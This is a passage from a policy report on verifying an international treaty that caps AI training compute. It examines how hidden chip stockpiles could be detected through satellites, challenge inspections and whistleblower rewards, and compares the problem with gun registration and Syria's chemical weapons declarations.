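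Scher and colleagues rate sales records, site inspections and monitoring of the black market as very useful to foreign inspectors at thresholds of both 1,000 and 100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue, in effect, that this information also becomes scarcer at small sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer public traces. They conclude that detection becomes intractable as the threshold falls. The ratings by Scher and colleagues assume that inspectors can get sales records and enter buildings, which a government hiding chips would try to prevent. A government searching for a private company's chips on its own territory can do both, so the ratings are more convincing in that case.

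Koopmanschap and Barten also consider owners who deliberately hide a site, a case the ratings do not treat separately. They think nobody could then rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips with full confidence, although they expect the larger one to be hard to hide.

### Underground, disguised and underwater sites

A state that wants to hide a large cluster could put it in a mine. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors can help detect underground sites, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. The state could also defeat them by damping the vibrations.

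Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They found that once such a site was running, satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water, and listening devices would usually have to be inside the country's territorial sea to pick it up. The site would be easier to detect during construction, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables and few shipyards can build the steel vessels that would house the chips. Hardware used for large training runs also needs constant repairs, so ships would have to keep returning to the same spot.

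They conclude that an underwater site is possible but a comparatively unlikely way to cheat. A mine, or a data centre disguised as a factory, would be much easier to maintain, and trucks could deliver the equipment without attracting attention. This is only mildly reassuring, because it means inspectors should worry more about ordinary industrial buildings, and there are far more of those.

### Chips in storage

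None of these remote methods works on chips in a warehouse. An eight-chip H100 server weighs 130 kilograms, so 1,000 H100s weigh about 16 tonnes, or one truckload. A stockpile of 100,000 would weigh about 1,600 tonnes and could fit in one large warehouse. An investigator would have to learn about the stockpile from a gap in the shipment records or from somebody who had seen it.

Stored chips can't train anything until somebody installs them, and a large stock needs a lot of electricity to run. A cheating state would want a building with power and cooling ready. Inspectors who can't find the chips could look for such buildings, for example a half-empty data centre or a closed smelter that still has its grid connection. If they wait until the chips are running, they will probably be too late, since 100,000 H100s would pass the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in less than three hours.

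Searching for suitable buildings does little to find small stocks. Almost any industrial estate could supply the 1.5 megawatts that 1,000 H100s need. Once installed, those chips would take 12 days to reach the limit, and investigators would see no unusual power load or building in that time.

### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected undeclared site. Article X of MIRI's draft treaty lets any member request one. If the governing council agrees, the country being inspected has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Until then, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave.

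With those guards in place, a large stock would be hard to remove. Removing 100,000 H100s in servers would take about 80 trucks, and the cooling equipment and cables would still be there when the inspectors arrived. The owner of 1,000 H100s would need only one truck, but that truck would have to get past the officials outside.

The weak point is that the council's vote must be unanimous, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. A request would also warn the suspect before the 24 hours began. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which is not in force, would require 30 of 51 votes in favour, so neither treaty gives the suspect a veto. Even so, no member of the Chemical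 Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, so an easier vote wouldn't guarantee that governments would use the power.

A veto would be politically damaging, because the other country would suspect the vetoing country of hiding something. Scher and colleagues also propose that the United States and China run their own verification efforts alongside the treaty body's, and the draft treaty allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against a violator. Those measures might deter a refusal, but they would not reveal what was in the building.

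The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. Suppose a country has 2,000 buildings that could each hold 1,000 H100s, and one of them does. Twenty random visits would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If a tip narrowed the search to 40 buildings, the chance would be 50 per cent.

### Who supplied the tips in nuclear cases

Nuclear inspectors have relied heavily on such tips. Baker found four states where the IAEA had investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and the agency's ordinary procedures were not the main reason for the investigation in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it investigated mainly or entirely because national intelligence agencies had told it where to look. In Iraq, it was using exceptional powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War.

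The IAEA received a tip about Syria's suspected reactor only after Israel had bombed it, and took several more years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Iran told the agency about its enrichment plant at Fordow shortly before Western governments announced it, reportedly because Iran had learned that their intelligence services already knew.

Four cases are a small sample, and almost all come from states that had not accepted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit suspected places at a day's notice. Inspectors with that right might do better, but they still have to know where to go. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol had undeclared material or activities.

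Baker suggests that even when intelligence services already know about an undeclared site, inspectors can make the accusation credible to other countries, which have little reason to trust a rival's secret sources. Inspectors can also show that a tip is wrong, which is useful because intelligence services make mistakes, as the search for Iraq's chemical weapons showed.

### A treaty body without spies

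The technical body in MIRI's draft would also depend on tips. It would have an office to receive intelligence from member states, but the draft does not oblige any state to collect or share it. Scher and colleagues think an obligation is unnecessary because every government would want to know whether somebody was building superintelligence.

A government that wants to find hidden chips may still keep a tip to itself to avoid exposing a spy, to hide how good its satellites are, or to protect an ally. This matters to a country like Brazil, which would depend largely on Washington to learn about hidden Chinese chips and on Beijing to learn about hidden American ones. The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, but it doesn't require them to share everything they receive with the body.

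Late tips would also be less useful than in nuclear cases. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at three suspected sites in Iran, and Iran struggled to explain them. If a government emptied a secret data centre before a visit, inspectors might find cables and cooling pipes, but nothing to show which chips had been there or what they had computed.

The treaty body could rely less on tips from governments if it bought commercial satellite images, as the IAEA has done since the 1990s, and demanded electricity and equipment records from every member. It would then have a reasonable chance of finding sites with more than 10,000 H100s. For smaller sites, it would still need tips from governments or insiders.

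### Could a large hidden stock stay secret?

Koopmanschap and Barten's findings suggest that a register cannot be complete when an agreement begins. The opposing view is that a large hidden stock would be too risky to keep, because its owner would have to evade many detection methods at once. Baker wants several layers of verification for this reason, and Harack and colleagues recommend combining tools with different weaknesses.

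Using several detection methods raises the chance of finding a hidden site. If satellites, electricity records, purchase records and human sources each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a site in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 per cent (1 − 0.7⁴). But the methods can fail together. A site in a mine with its own generators could escape both the satellites and the electricity records, which would reduce the chance to 51 per cent. Satellites and electricity records are useless for finding chips in storage.

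Splitting a hidden stockpile across several sites helps a cheat less than it seems to. Ten sites of 1,000 chips would each be much harder to spot than one site of 10,000. But if each had a 10 per cent chance of being discovered in a year, investigators would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, and its purchase records or staff could lead them to the others.

Speed is the bigger problem for the second view. Baker describes how the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a missile banned by their 1987 treaty. The accusation came about five years after development began. That delay was probably tolerable, because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. A hidden cluster could do harm much sooner. By Scher and colleagues' figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of 2025, took about four times the draft's limit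 on computation. At the speeds assumed in the draft, 1,000 hidden H100s could do that much in about seven weeks.

The overlapping methods therefore look strong enough to deter a company, and perhaps a government, from hiding 100,000 chips, but they can't show that no hidden cluster of 1,000 exists. That gap might be acceptable for a rule about the largest training runs. Under MIRI's halt, though, anyone who already has the chips could still do forbidden runs.

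Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the authorities tracked every new chip, a hidden stock could not grow after the agreement began. Investigators could keep looking for years while the hidden chips wore out. But the computation needed for a given capability has been falling threefold each year. If that continued, within two years a cluster too small for satellites to find reliably would be able to do work that takes 10,000 chips today.

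## Whistleblowers and public reporting

Chips in crates give off no heat and use no electricity, but people still have to order, transport and guard them. Landlords and accountants also see part of the arrangement, as do electricians and repair technicians once the chips are running. Any of these people could reveal a stockpile that satellites can't find. The scheme alleged in the Super Micro case, for instance, needed people to repack servers and prepare dummy servers.

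Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as two of six largely independent layers of verification. They consider both relatively simple but say their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a cheater has, how loyal those accomplices are and how well they lie.

### How long a secret lasts

Suppose that n people know about a hidden stock, that each has a probability q of reporting it within a year, and that they decide independently of one another. The chance that the secret survives the year is:

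(1 − q)^n

If each of 200 insiders has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the stock, the probability that none of them does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The probability that at least one does is therefore about 87 per cent. The table gives this probability for other values.

| Insiders | q = 1% | q = 0.1% | q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
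| 2,000 | almost 100% | 86% | 18% |

A warehouse of crated chips might have 20 insiders and a working data centre might have 200, though both numbers are guesses. Nobody has measured q for hidden chips. In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated a similar probability from three secrets that had come out, including American surveillance programmes, and his lowest figure was about 4 in a million per year. But he counted large workforces as insiders, which makes his estimate too low for the few people who really knew.

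The model's weakest assumption is that insiders decide independently. An employer with a secret chooses staff for their loyalty, and they all face the same threats. If the police arrest one informant, everybody else becomes more cautious. Suppose that the staff at nine sites in ten will never talk, and that each of the 200 insiders at the tenth has a 10 per cent chance of reporting. The average chance is still 1 per cent, but the probability that a randomly chosen site stays secret for the year rises from 13 per cent to about 90 per cent.

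The number of people involved can also be a poor guide to the chance of a report, because many of them may not know what they are working on. The Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. It operated for about fifteen years before one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed what it did. If 30,000 people had understood the programme's purpose and each had had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the secret would probably have come out within weeks. Many of them evidently did not understand it. Similarly, a driver who delivers sealed crates to a warehouse will not recognise an undeclared AI server unless somebody has told him what one looks like.

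### Societal verification and its record

Societal verification means relying on citizens and insiders to report violations of an agreement. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, when Seymour Melman of Columbia University edited a study of disarmament that discussed "inspection by the people". Its best-known advocate was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Rotblat argued that technical inspection could never give complete assurance in a world without nuclear weapons. He wanted the disarmament treaty to require every state to pass a law making it each citizen's right and duty to report violations to an international authority. He saw that loyalty to their own country would discourage people from reporting, and hoped that education would widen it into loyalty to humanity.

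Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear plant near Dimona until 1985, secretly took about sixty photographs there. He gave them to The Sunday Times of London, which published his account in October 1986, along with an expert estimate that Israel had material for 100 to 200 warheads. By then Israeli agents had lured him to Rome, drugged him and shipped him to Israel. A court sentenced him to 18 years, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

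Vanunu's case allows a crude estimate of q. The newspaper reported that about 150 people were allowed into the underground building he had photographed, which had operated for roughly twenty years. One public report in 3,000 person-years puts q at about 0.03 per cent a year for each person. At that rate, a secret known to 200 people would have a 6 per cent chance of coming out each year. This estimate is probably too high for secret programmes in general, because it comes from one that leaked. Vanunu's report also had little practical effect, because Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so no inspectors had the right to follow it up.

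In Iran a public report led to inspections, but its source is in dispute. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the political wing of an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a fuel factory, but inspectors who went there in February 2003 found an enrichment plant under construction. The council credited its own network inside Iran. Several journalists have since reported that Israeli intelligence supplied the information, and American agencies apparently knew about Natanz already. The case is the strongest success for societal verification in the nuclear field if the exiles found the sites themselves, rather than being used by a government to publish what its spies had found.

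Outsiders can also notice that something has gone missing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. An AI researcher might similarly notice that a dozen colleagues have left for an obscure company.

Neighbours of a small data centre may hear its fans or watch electricians install a new transformer. If the register is secret, they can't tell whether the owner has declared the site. A telephone line would let them report it anyway. The caller would give an address, and an official would check it against the register without telling the caller the result.

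### How the American securities regulator pays informants

Some governments pay people who report violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, has run a large reward programme since Congress authorised it in 2010. When someone volunteers original information that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, the SEC pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

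Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that an informant who has done nothing wrong should get the full 30 per cent, as long as that comes to no more than $5 million. Otherwise it weighs how significant the information was and how much the person helped investigators. In 2025 it cut eight awards because the informant had waited too long and four because the informant had taken part in or profited from the misconduct. Fines from violators pay for the whole scheme.

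The National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) gives four years of totals. Each fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million |

Few people who send tips to the SEC receive an award. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, counts 65 awards in 2026, 48 in 2025 and 47 in 2024. The 2026 figure is about one award for every 400 tips received that year, although the SEC usually pays for tips it received years earlier. A few awards can also make up a large share of a year's total. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), two people shared about $98 million of that year's $255 million.

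The number of tips is a poor measure of how many people come forward, because two individuals sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025 and over 14,000 the year before. Without them, the total would have risen from about 10,000 to about 15,000 while awards collapsed. Lower payouts evidently did not deter people immediately, though advocates for whistleblowers expect that they eventually will. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC annual report confirms decline in whistleblower award payments* cites a 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found that monetary awards encourage reporting.

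A whistleblower can give a useful tip and still receive no award. In 2025 the SEC recognised an informant who had identified key witnesses and saved its staff a great deal of time, but it paid nothing because it had collected no money from the violator. This could happen often in chip smuggling cases, because smugglers tend to work through front companies with few assets.

### A reward for reporting smuggled chips

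A bill in Congress, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would set up a similar programme at BIS, the US export-control office. The text the Senate adopted on 20 May 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026) covers all violations of American export controls, though its sponsors had AI chips in mind.

| Subject | Terms in the Senate text |
|---|---|
| Award | 10 to 30 per cent of the fine collected |
| Who may claim | Individuals of any nationality, except those on US sanctions or export blacklists and federal employees doing their jobs |
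| Anonymity | Allowed for reporting, but BIS may require a name before it pays |
| Speed | A decision within 60 days on whether the report is credible, and an update at least every 90 days |
| False reports | No award unless the informant reports under penalty of perjury; BIS may ban people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible |
| Retaliation | An informant who loses a job can sue to get it back, with double back pay and legal costs |

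Foreigners are eligible, which matters because most diversion happens abroad. A warehouse clerk in Malaysia could report anonymously through an American lawyer. But the clerk could hardly use the protection against retaliation, because American courts have little power over a Malaysian employer.

Fines on large companies would yield attractive rewards. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Under the bill, a qualifying informant could have received $30 million to $90 million of that. IAPS's *Issue Brief* predicts that the programme would probably pay for itself, and says the SEC's version helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade.

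The bill suits a chip registry less well. It offers rewards for information that leads to a fine or the forfeiture of property, but calculates them only from fines. Somebody whose tip let officials seize 1,000 smuggled H100s from a bankrupt front company might get nothing. Under the bill, BIS "may" pay an award, whereas the SEC must. Compliance staff and internal auditors are well placed to notice a false end user, but they generally can't claim an award unless they first report internally and wait 120 days, or can show that the company is obstructing an investigation or is about to cause serious financial harm. The bill also covers only export violations, so nobody could claim a reward for reporting an undeclared cluster in Texas that had never crossed a border.

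The Senate passed the bill unanimously, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson had introduced a House version in December 2025. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* reports that this version pays whistleblowers only when the collected fine exceeds $1 million. In June the bill was still pending in the House, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). It was not among the three chip bills that The Korea Times found in the Senate's version of the defence bill in November. If the House does not pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

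### What the AI treaties offer informants

Article X of MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would protect anyone who in good faith reports hidden chips, undeclared data centres or forbidden training. The treaty's technical body would run confidential reporting channels and keep informants anonymous if they wish. Non-disclosure agreements would not bind informants, and member states could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them. Their family members and close associates would have the same protection. States would also offer informants and their families asylum and help them travel safely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 treaty text for a worldwide cap on computing power also provides for whistleblower protection.

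MIRI's draft also relies on interviews, mainly to check its ban on certain AI research. Interviews could help with chips as well, because the government would not know which interviewee had informed on it. Suppose ten of a data centre's 200 employees know that some of its chips have gone to a secret site. If inspectors pick 30 employees at random and speak to each alone, they have about an 81 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of the ten. Baker and colleagues also expect inspectors to look for inconsistent stories. They say better lie detection might help one day but warn that governments could abuse it.

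Such interviews are hard to hold inside the country under inspection, as UN inspectors found in Iraq. In November 2002 the Security Council gave them the right to question Iraqis in private and to take them abroad with their families. Many scientists asked to have an official or a tape recorder present, probably to prove to their own government that they had revealed nothing. By early March 2003 only about ten had agreed to speak on the inspectors' terms. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Security Council that interviews free of undue influence were difficult to arrange inside Iraq.

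An offer of asylum also fails if a relative stays behind or the informant goes home. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in 1995 and returned to Iraq the following February after being promised a pardon. Gunmen from his clan killed him within days.

### False tips and planted informants

Asylum and money also give people a reason to lie. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball sought asylum in Germany and told its intelligence service that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The American government used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion, and in 2011 he admitted making it up. Exile groups can be unreliable too. In 2015 the group that had exposed Natanz said it had found another secret plant, in Tehran, but independent analysts traced its photograph of a heavy door to the website of a safe manufacturer.

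Even honest mistakes could overwhelm a small office. Suppose an authority receives 5,000 tips a year and one in 100 is right. If a first check passes 80 per cent of the right tips and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, about 40 right and 250 wrong tips remain, so about one in seven inspections would find hidden chips. A second, independent check of the same quality would leave about 32 right and 12 wrong tips.

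A register would be a good first check on a tip. Investigators could ask the informant for a photograph of a server's label and look up the serial number. If the manufacturer sold the server and nobody has declared it, the tip deserves attention, since someone who had invented the story would find it hard to supply the number of a missing server. If the register lists the server at a declared address, a single question to the holder might settle the matter.

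Governments have more dangerous motives than individuals for giving false tips. A state that hides chips could send false informants to use up the 20 challenge inspections a year that MIRI's draft allows in each country, or to find out from investigators' questions what they already know. A rival could invent a tip to get inspectors into a military base. Requiring a second kind of evidence, such as electricity records, would stop the crudest attempts. But it would also delay action on genuine tips about stored chips, which may leave no other evidence.

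Reports need to be judged quickly. The American bill gives BIS 60 days to judge each one, five times as long as 1,000 hidden H100s would need to reach the training limit in MIRI's draft. Whistleblower lawyers think AI is leading to a surge of tips (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*). The number of tips to the SEC did not rise in 2026, but if software can write a plausible accusation in seconds, offices that handle tips will need faster ways to sort them.

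### When the violator is the state

Secrecy law is a serious obstacle to reports about government projects. An American who gave an international body classified details of a government cluster would risk prosecution, even if the cluster broke a treaty that the United States had signed. In China, the security ministry has also offered rewards for reports of spying since 2022, which can exceed 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). A colleague seeking the reward might report a technician who contacted foreign inspectors.

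Each government could change its secrecy law when it joined the agreement, and other members could read the new law and object if it left out military sites. Baker and colleagues favour narrow programmes in which staff report violations confidentially to verifiers rather than publishing them. A government could then let an employee disclose that a data centre exists but not what the army does there. A government that had decided to cheat would presumably still punish the informant under some other charge.

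Rewards lose most of their effect when the violator is a government. The SEC and the proposed BIS programme both pay rewards out of the violator's fine, and nobody can collect a fine from a government that denies everything. A treaty body could pay fixed sums from its own budget, but the offer has to reach people who can act on it. In 1953 the United States dropped leaflets over North Korea promising $100,000 to the first pilot who delivered a Soviet-built MiG-15. The pilot No Kum-sok landed one near Seoul that September and said he had never heard of the reward.

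The people who revealed state secrets mostly did so from abroad. Vanunu spoke to journalists only after losing his job and leaving Israel, and Pasechnik defected during a business trip to Paris. A government that hides chips could therefore bar the people who know about them from leaving the country. But engineers who used to attend foreign conferences would then suddenly stop going, and inspectors could notice this and ask to interview them.

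## Who would comply, and what happens when the numbers do not match

Whistleblowers matter most when someone is hiding chips. Most holders would have nothing to hide, and for them compliance would mean paperwork, visits and perhaps the removal of their chips. The examples below follow MIRI's draft treaty, or the other proposals where the draft has no rule, and treat every chip as an H100.

### Duties of four holders

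| Holder | What it files | What it moves | What inspectors check | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with 50,000 chips | Every chip by hall and rack, updates every 90 days, a daily repair log | Nothing, if its building is secure enough | Exits at all times, random chips every day | Chips leave without approval, or a hall contains undeclared ones |
| Firm leasing 200 chips | Every chip and the lessor's name, which the lessor confirms | All 200, to a monitored site | The chips before the move, then the empty server room | The firm keeps some back or passes them on without notice |
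| Broker with 40 in stock | A stock list and every purchase and sale | The stock, to sealed storage until it sells | Opened boxes against the stock list | A sale without notice, or to an invented buyer |
| State laboratory with 2,000 chips | The full list to its own government; other states get totals and a sealed code | Probably nothing | Exits, and whatever rooms the host agrees to open | The government hides chips or refuses access |

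The cloud company has the most to file but probably the least trouble filing it, since it already tracks its equipment. At the failure rate cited earlier, it would replace about 225 chips a year. Each replacement takes one chip off the list and adds another, so the company would record about 450 changes a year and could make a mistake in any of them.

The leasing firm has to file because it keeps the chips in its own server room, which a cloud customer does not.

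The broker's 40 boxed chips exceed the limit of 16, so they form a covered cluster even though none is running. The treaty requires 14 days' notice, which would delay every sale. At about $25,000 a chip, the stock is worth $1 million, so a two-week delay in selling all of it would cost about $4,000 in interest at 10 per cent a year. Keeping 13 or 14 chips at each of three addresses would put each site under the limit, but the draft forbids splitting a cluster to avoid the duty.

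A government can punish any of the first three holders for cheating, but if it orders the laboratory to cheat, the government is the violator and only other states can respond.

### Gun registration in Canada, New Zealand and New York

No government has yet made all owners of AI chips register the ones they already have. Gun laws are the closest comparison, because several governments have ordered people to register or surrender guns they had bought legally.

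| Campaign | Estimated stock | Registered or surrendered | Share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, all firearms, by 2006 | 7.9 million | About 7 million | About 89% | Just under C$1 billion, including licensing |
| New Zealand, newly banned firearms, 2019–20 | 55,000 to 240,000 | 61,332 | 26% to over 100% | About NZ$120 million in compensation, plus roughly NZ$35 million in administration |
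| New York State, assault weapons, 2013–14 | About 1 million | 44,485 | About 4% | Free to owners |

Canada began registering rifles and shotguns in 1998 and set a deadline of January 2003. The estimate of 7.9 million guns came from a telephone survey for the government, and some owners may not have admitted to having any. Opponents argued from old import records that the true stock was about twice as large, which would put the registration rate below 50 per cent. The figures in the table also include handguns, which had required registration since 1934, so the rate for rifles and shotguns alone was slightly lower.

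The Canadian register was also unreliable. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *New management has fixed some inherited problems but serious issues remain* (2006) describes a computer system that grew in cost from C$32 million to more than C$90 million and still did not work three years after its planned completion. According to the Office's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006), the register had never assessed the quality of its data and relied on volunteers to verify entries. A member of parliament told a committee that he knew somebody who had registered a hair dryer, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

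New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons after the Christchurch mosque shootings of March 2019 and paid owners to give them up. The police estimate of the stock was too vague to show how many owners complied. *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police, but cost blowout* (1News, 2020) reports that owners had handed in or modified 61,332 firearms by February 2020, more than the lowest estimate of the stock and about a quarter of the highest. The auditor-general concluded that nobody could judge the scheme's effectiveness without a better figure for the stock, the NZ Herald reported. The compensation figure in the table is a forecast from the NZ Herald. The administration figure comes from *$139m gun buyback a disaster from start to finish*, a press release by ACT New Zealand, a party that opposed the scheme.

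Better records might have helped. In the New Zealand National Party's *Gun buyback scheme not worth the money spent*, another opposition party complained that customs and the police both recorded imported guns but the police never reconciled the two sets of records. A chip authority would have to reconcile its records before it invited declarations. Otherwise, if filings fell short, it could not tell whether people were hiding chips or its estimate was too high.

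A 2013 New York law gave owners of rifles newly classed as assault weapons until April 2014 to register them. The state police released the number registered only after a lawsuit. The firearms industry's trade association estimated that there were a million such rifles in the state, but it opposed the law and had a reason to make compliance look low. Some owners also complied without registering, by selling their rifles outside the state or removing the features that brought them under the law. Even if there were only 200,000 of the rifles, however, fewer than a quarter were registered.

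### Why chip owners would probably do better

Canada had around two million gun owners, and any of them could hide a gun by saying nothing. Five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, and they list their chips in accounts that auditors check. To hide 1,000 H100s, a company would have to explain what happened to about $25 million worth of equipment, and several employees would have to go along with the explanation.

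Data centre owners depend on their suppliers for replacement parts, software updates and, before long, newer chips. Convergence Analysis suggests that the United States could threaten to remove foreign companies that refuse to report from American supply chains, which would include cutting off future chips. That is a serious threat to a company that plans to grow, but a much weaker one to someone who already uses smuggled chips and repair shops in Shenzhen.

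Chip owners also have motives to stay off the register. Gun owners often feared that registration would lead to confiscation, and chip owners could reasonably fear the same from a treaty meant to make chips easier to disable.

The gun figures can give a rough range for the chips that are hardest to reach. Named companies and Chinese owners held about 16.8 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025. The range assumes that Beijing takes part, that these owners register all their chips, and that the remaining owners behave like gun owners.

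| Remaining owners register at | Share of all computing power registered | Unregistered H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's rate (89%) | 98% | about 400,000 |
| New York's rate (4%) | 84% | about 3.2 million |

The remaining owners are mostly businesses, so they would probably comply at a much higher rate than New York's gun owners did. But they also include the first buyers of many smuggled chips, who are unlikely to want to explain where those chips went. The result in the first row would look like a great success, but it leaves enough computing power for 400 hidden clusters of 1,000 H100s.

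### From a query to a finding of breach

Suppose that Nvidia's records list 50,300 chips for the cloud company, which has declared 50,000. The authority has the serial numbers of the other 300. On the assumptions in MIRI's draft about speed and utilisation, the time those chips would need to reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is:

days to the limit ≈ 11,700 ÷ number of missing H100s

For 300 chips the answer is 39 days. An inquiry should therefore finish within about five weeks, and the authority could set deadlines like these:

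| Step | By day | What happens | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | The authority sends the 300 numbers and suspends transfers from the site | The numbers appear elsewhere in the company's filings |
| Corrected filing | 6 | The company adds or removes entries and attaches evidence | Repair tickets, invoices or scrap certificates cover all 300 |
| Recount | 10 | Inspectors count the halls and storerooms | The chips are there |
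| Interviews | 15 | Inspectors question technicians and the carrier separately | The accounts agree and lead to the chips |
| Short-notice access | 22 | Inspectors visit any other address that has come up | They find the chips, or proof of their destruction |
| Finding | 35 | The authority decides, after the company has replied | |

Most cases should be resolved in the first two steps. A mismatch would typically come from a pallet in a warehouse, a subsidiary that filed separately or a batch returned under warranty. Baker lists both requests for additional information and challenge inspections among the methods nuclear inspectors use, and a request costs much less than an inspection.

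If 5,000 chips were missing, the authority would have a little over two days under the formula. It could not wait for a corrected filing, so it should send inspectors on the first day. If 20 were missing, it would have more than a year and a half, and letters would be enough.

The authority also needs a third finding, "unresolved", besides "cleared" and "in breach". Some missing chips will have gone to scrap dealers that no longer exist, and neither the company nor the authority will be able to prove it. Otherwise, officials would have to clear a company they still suspected or accuse it without enough evidence. The authority could keep the serial numbers of unresolved chips on a watch list and reopen the case if one later turned up in a repair shop or responded to a location check.

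### Syria's seventeen amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other states helped remove and destroy all of them. In April 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the convention, sent a team to check whether the declaration was complete.

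The team had few documents to work with. According to the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), Syria often claimed that the original records did not exist or that it could not obtain them. The two sides agreed to fill the gaps with technical meetings, interviews, site visits and laboratory samples. Syrian officials were present throughout, including at the interviews, and received copies of the recordings.

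Syria then amended its declaration 17 times. It added a production facility, four research sites, work on five more chemical agents and several thousand munitions. It had first declared four agents, and an earlier OPCW report describes how it admitted to others one by one after consultations and sampling. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Following Discussions Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2021) notes that every amendment was in line with what the inspectors had found. At one site, samples taken over seven years repeatedly showed traces of nerve agent. Inspectors held 13 interviews about it and heard accounts that contradicted the government's.

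By 2020, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab affairs, it was clear that Syria had either kept some sarin or started making it again. That July the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021 the member states took away its vote and its right to hold office in the organisation. Consultations also stopped that month because Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. By September 2023 the inspectors had raised 24 issues and resolved four.

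Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors cooperated. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists over 100 suspect locations besides the 26 Syria had declared. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In June the new government added a production facility, two storage sites and munitions to the declaration it had inherited, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In November the inspectors' chief reported that a team had identified more suspected equipment (Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026)).

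The OPCW was right to doubt Syria's chemical weapons declaration, but twelve years of queries, interviews and samples did not produce a complete one, and it took a change of government to get it. A chip authority that met the same resistance would be in a worse position because it would have no chemical samples to show that a declaration was false.

The OPCW reports that even under Syria's new government, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location in the Aleppo area, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. An authority that learns of undeclared chips should therefore seal them the same day and settle the paperwork afterwards.

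### Telling mistakes from cheating

Most mismatches would be innocent. Suppose 10,000 holders file declarations, 500 make a mistake and ten are cheating. If the authority treated every mismatch as cheating, it would wrongly accuse 50 companies for each cheat it caught. Honest holders would stop sending corrections once they learned that doing so led to a police investigation. Canada's experience is another reason for restraint, since a register with poor data will produce mismatches that are the authority's own fault.

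The most serious consequences of a mismatch are between states. Other governments mistook Iraq's missing paperwork for a hidden stockpile. With Syria, the risk was that they would accept deliberate concealment as error, because Syria could present each new amendment to its declaration as the last correction of an honest mistake.

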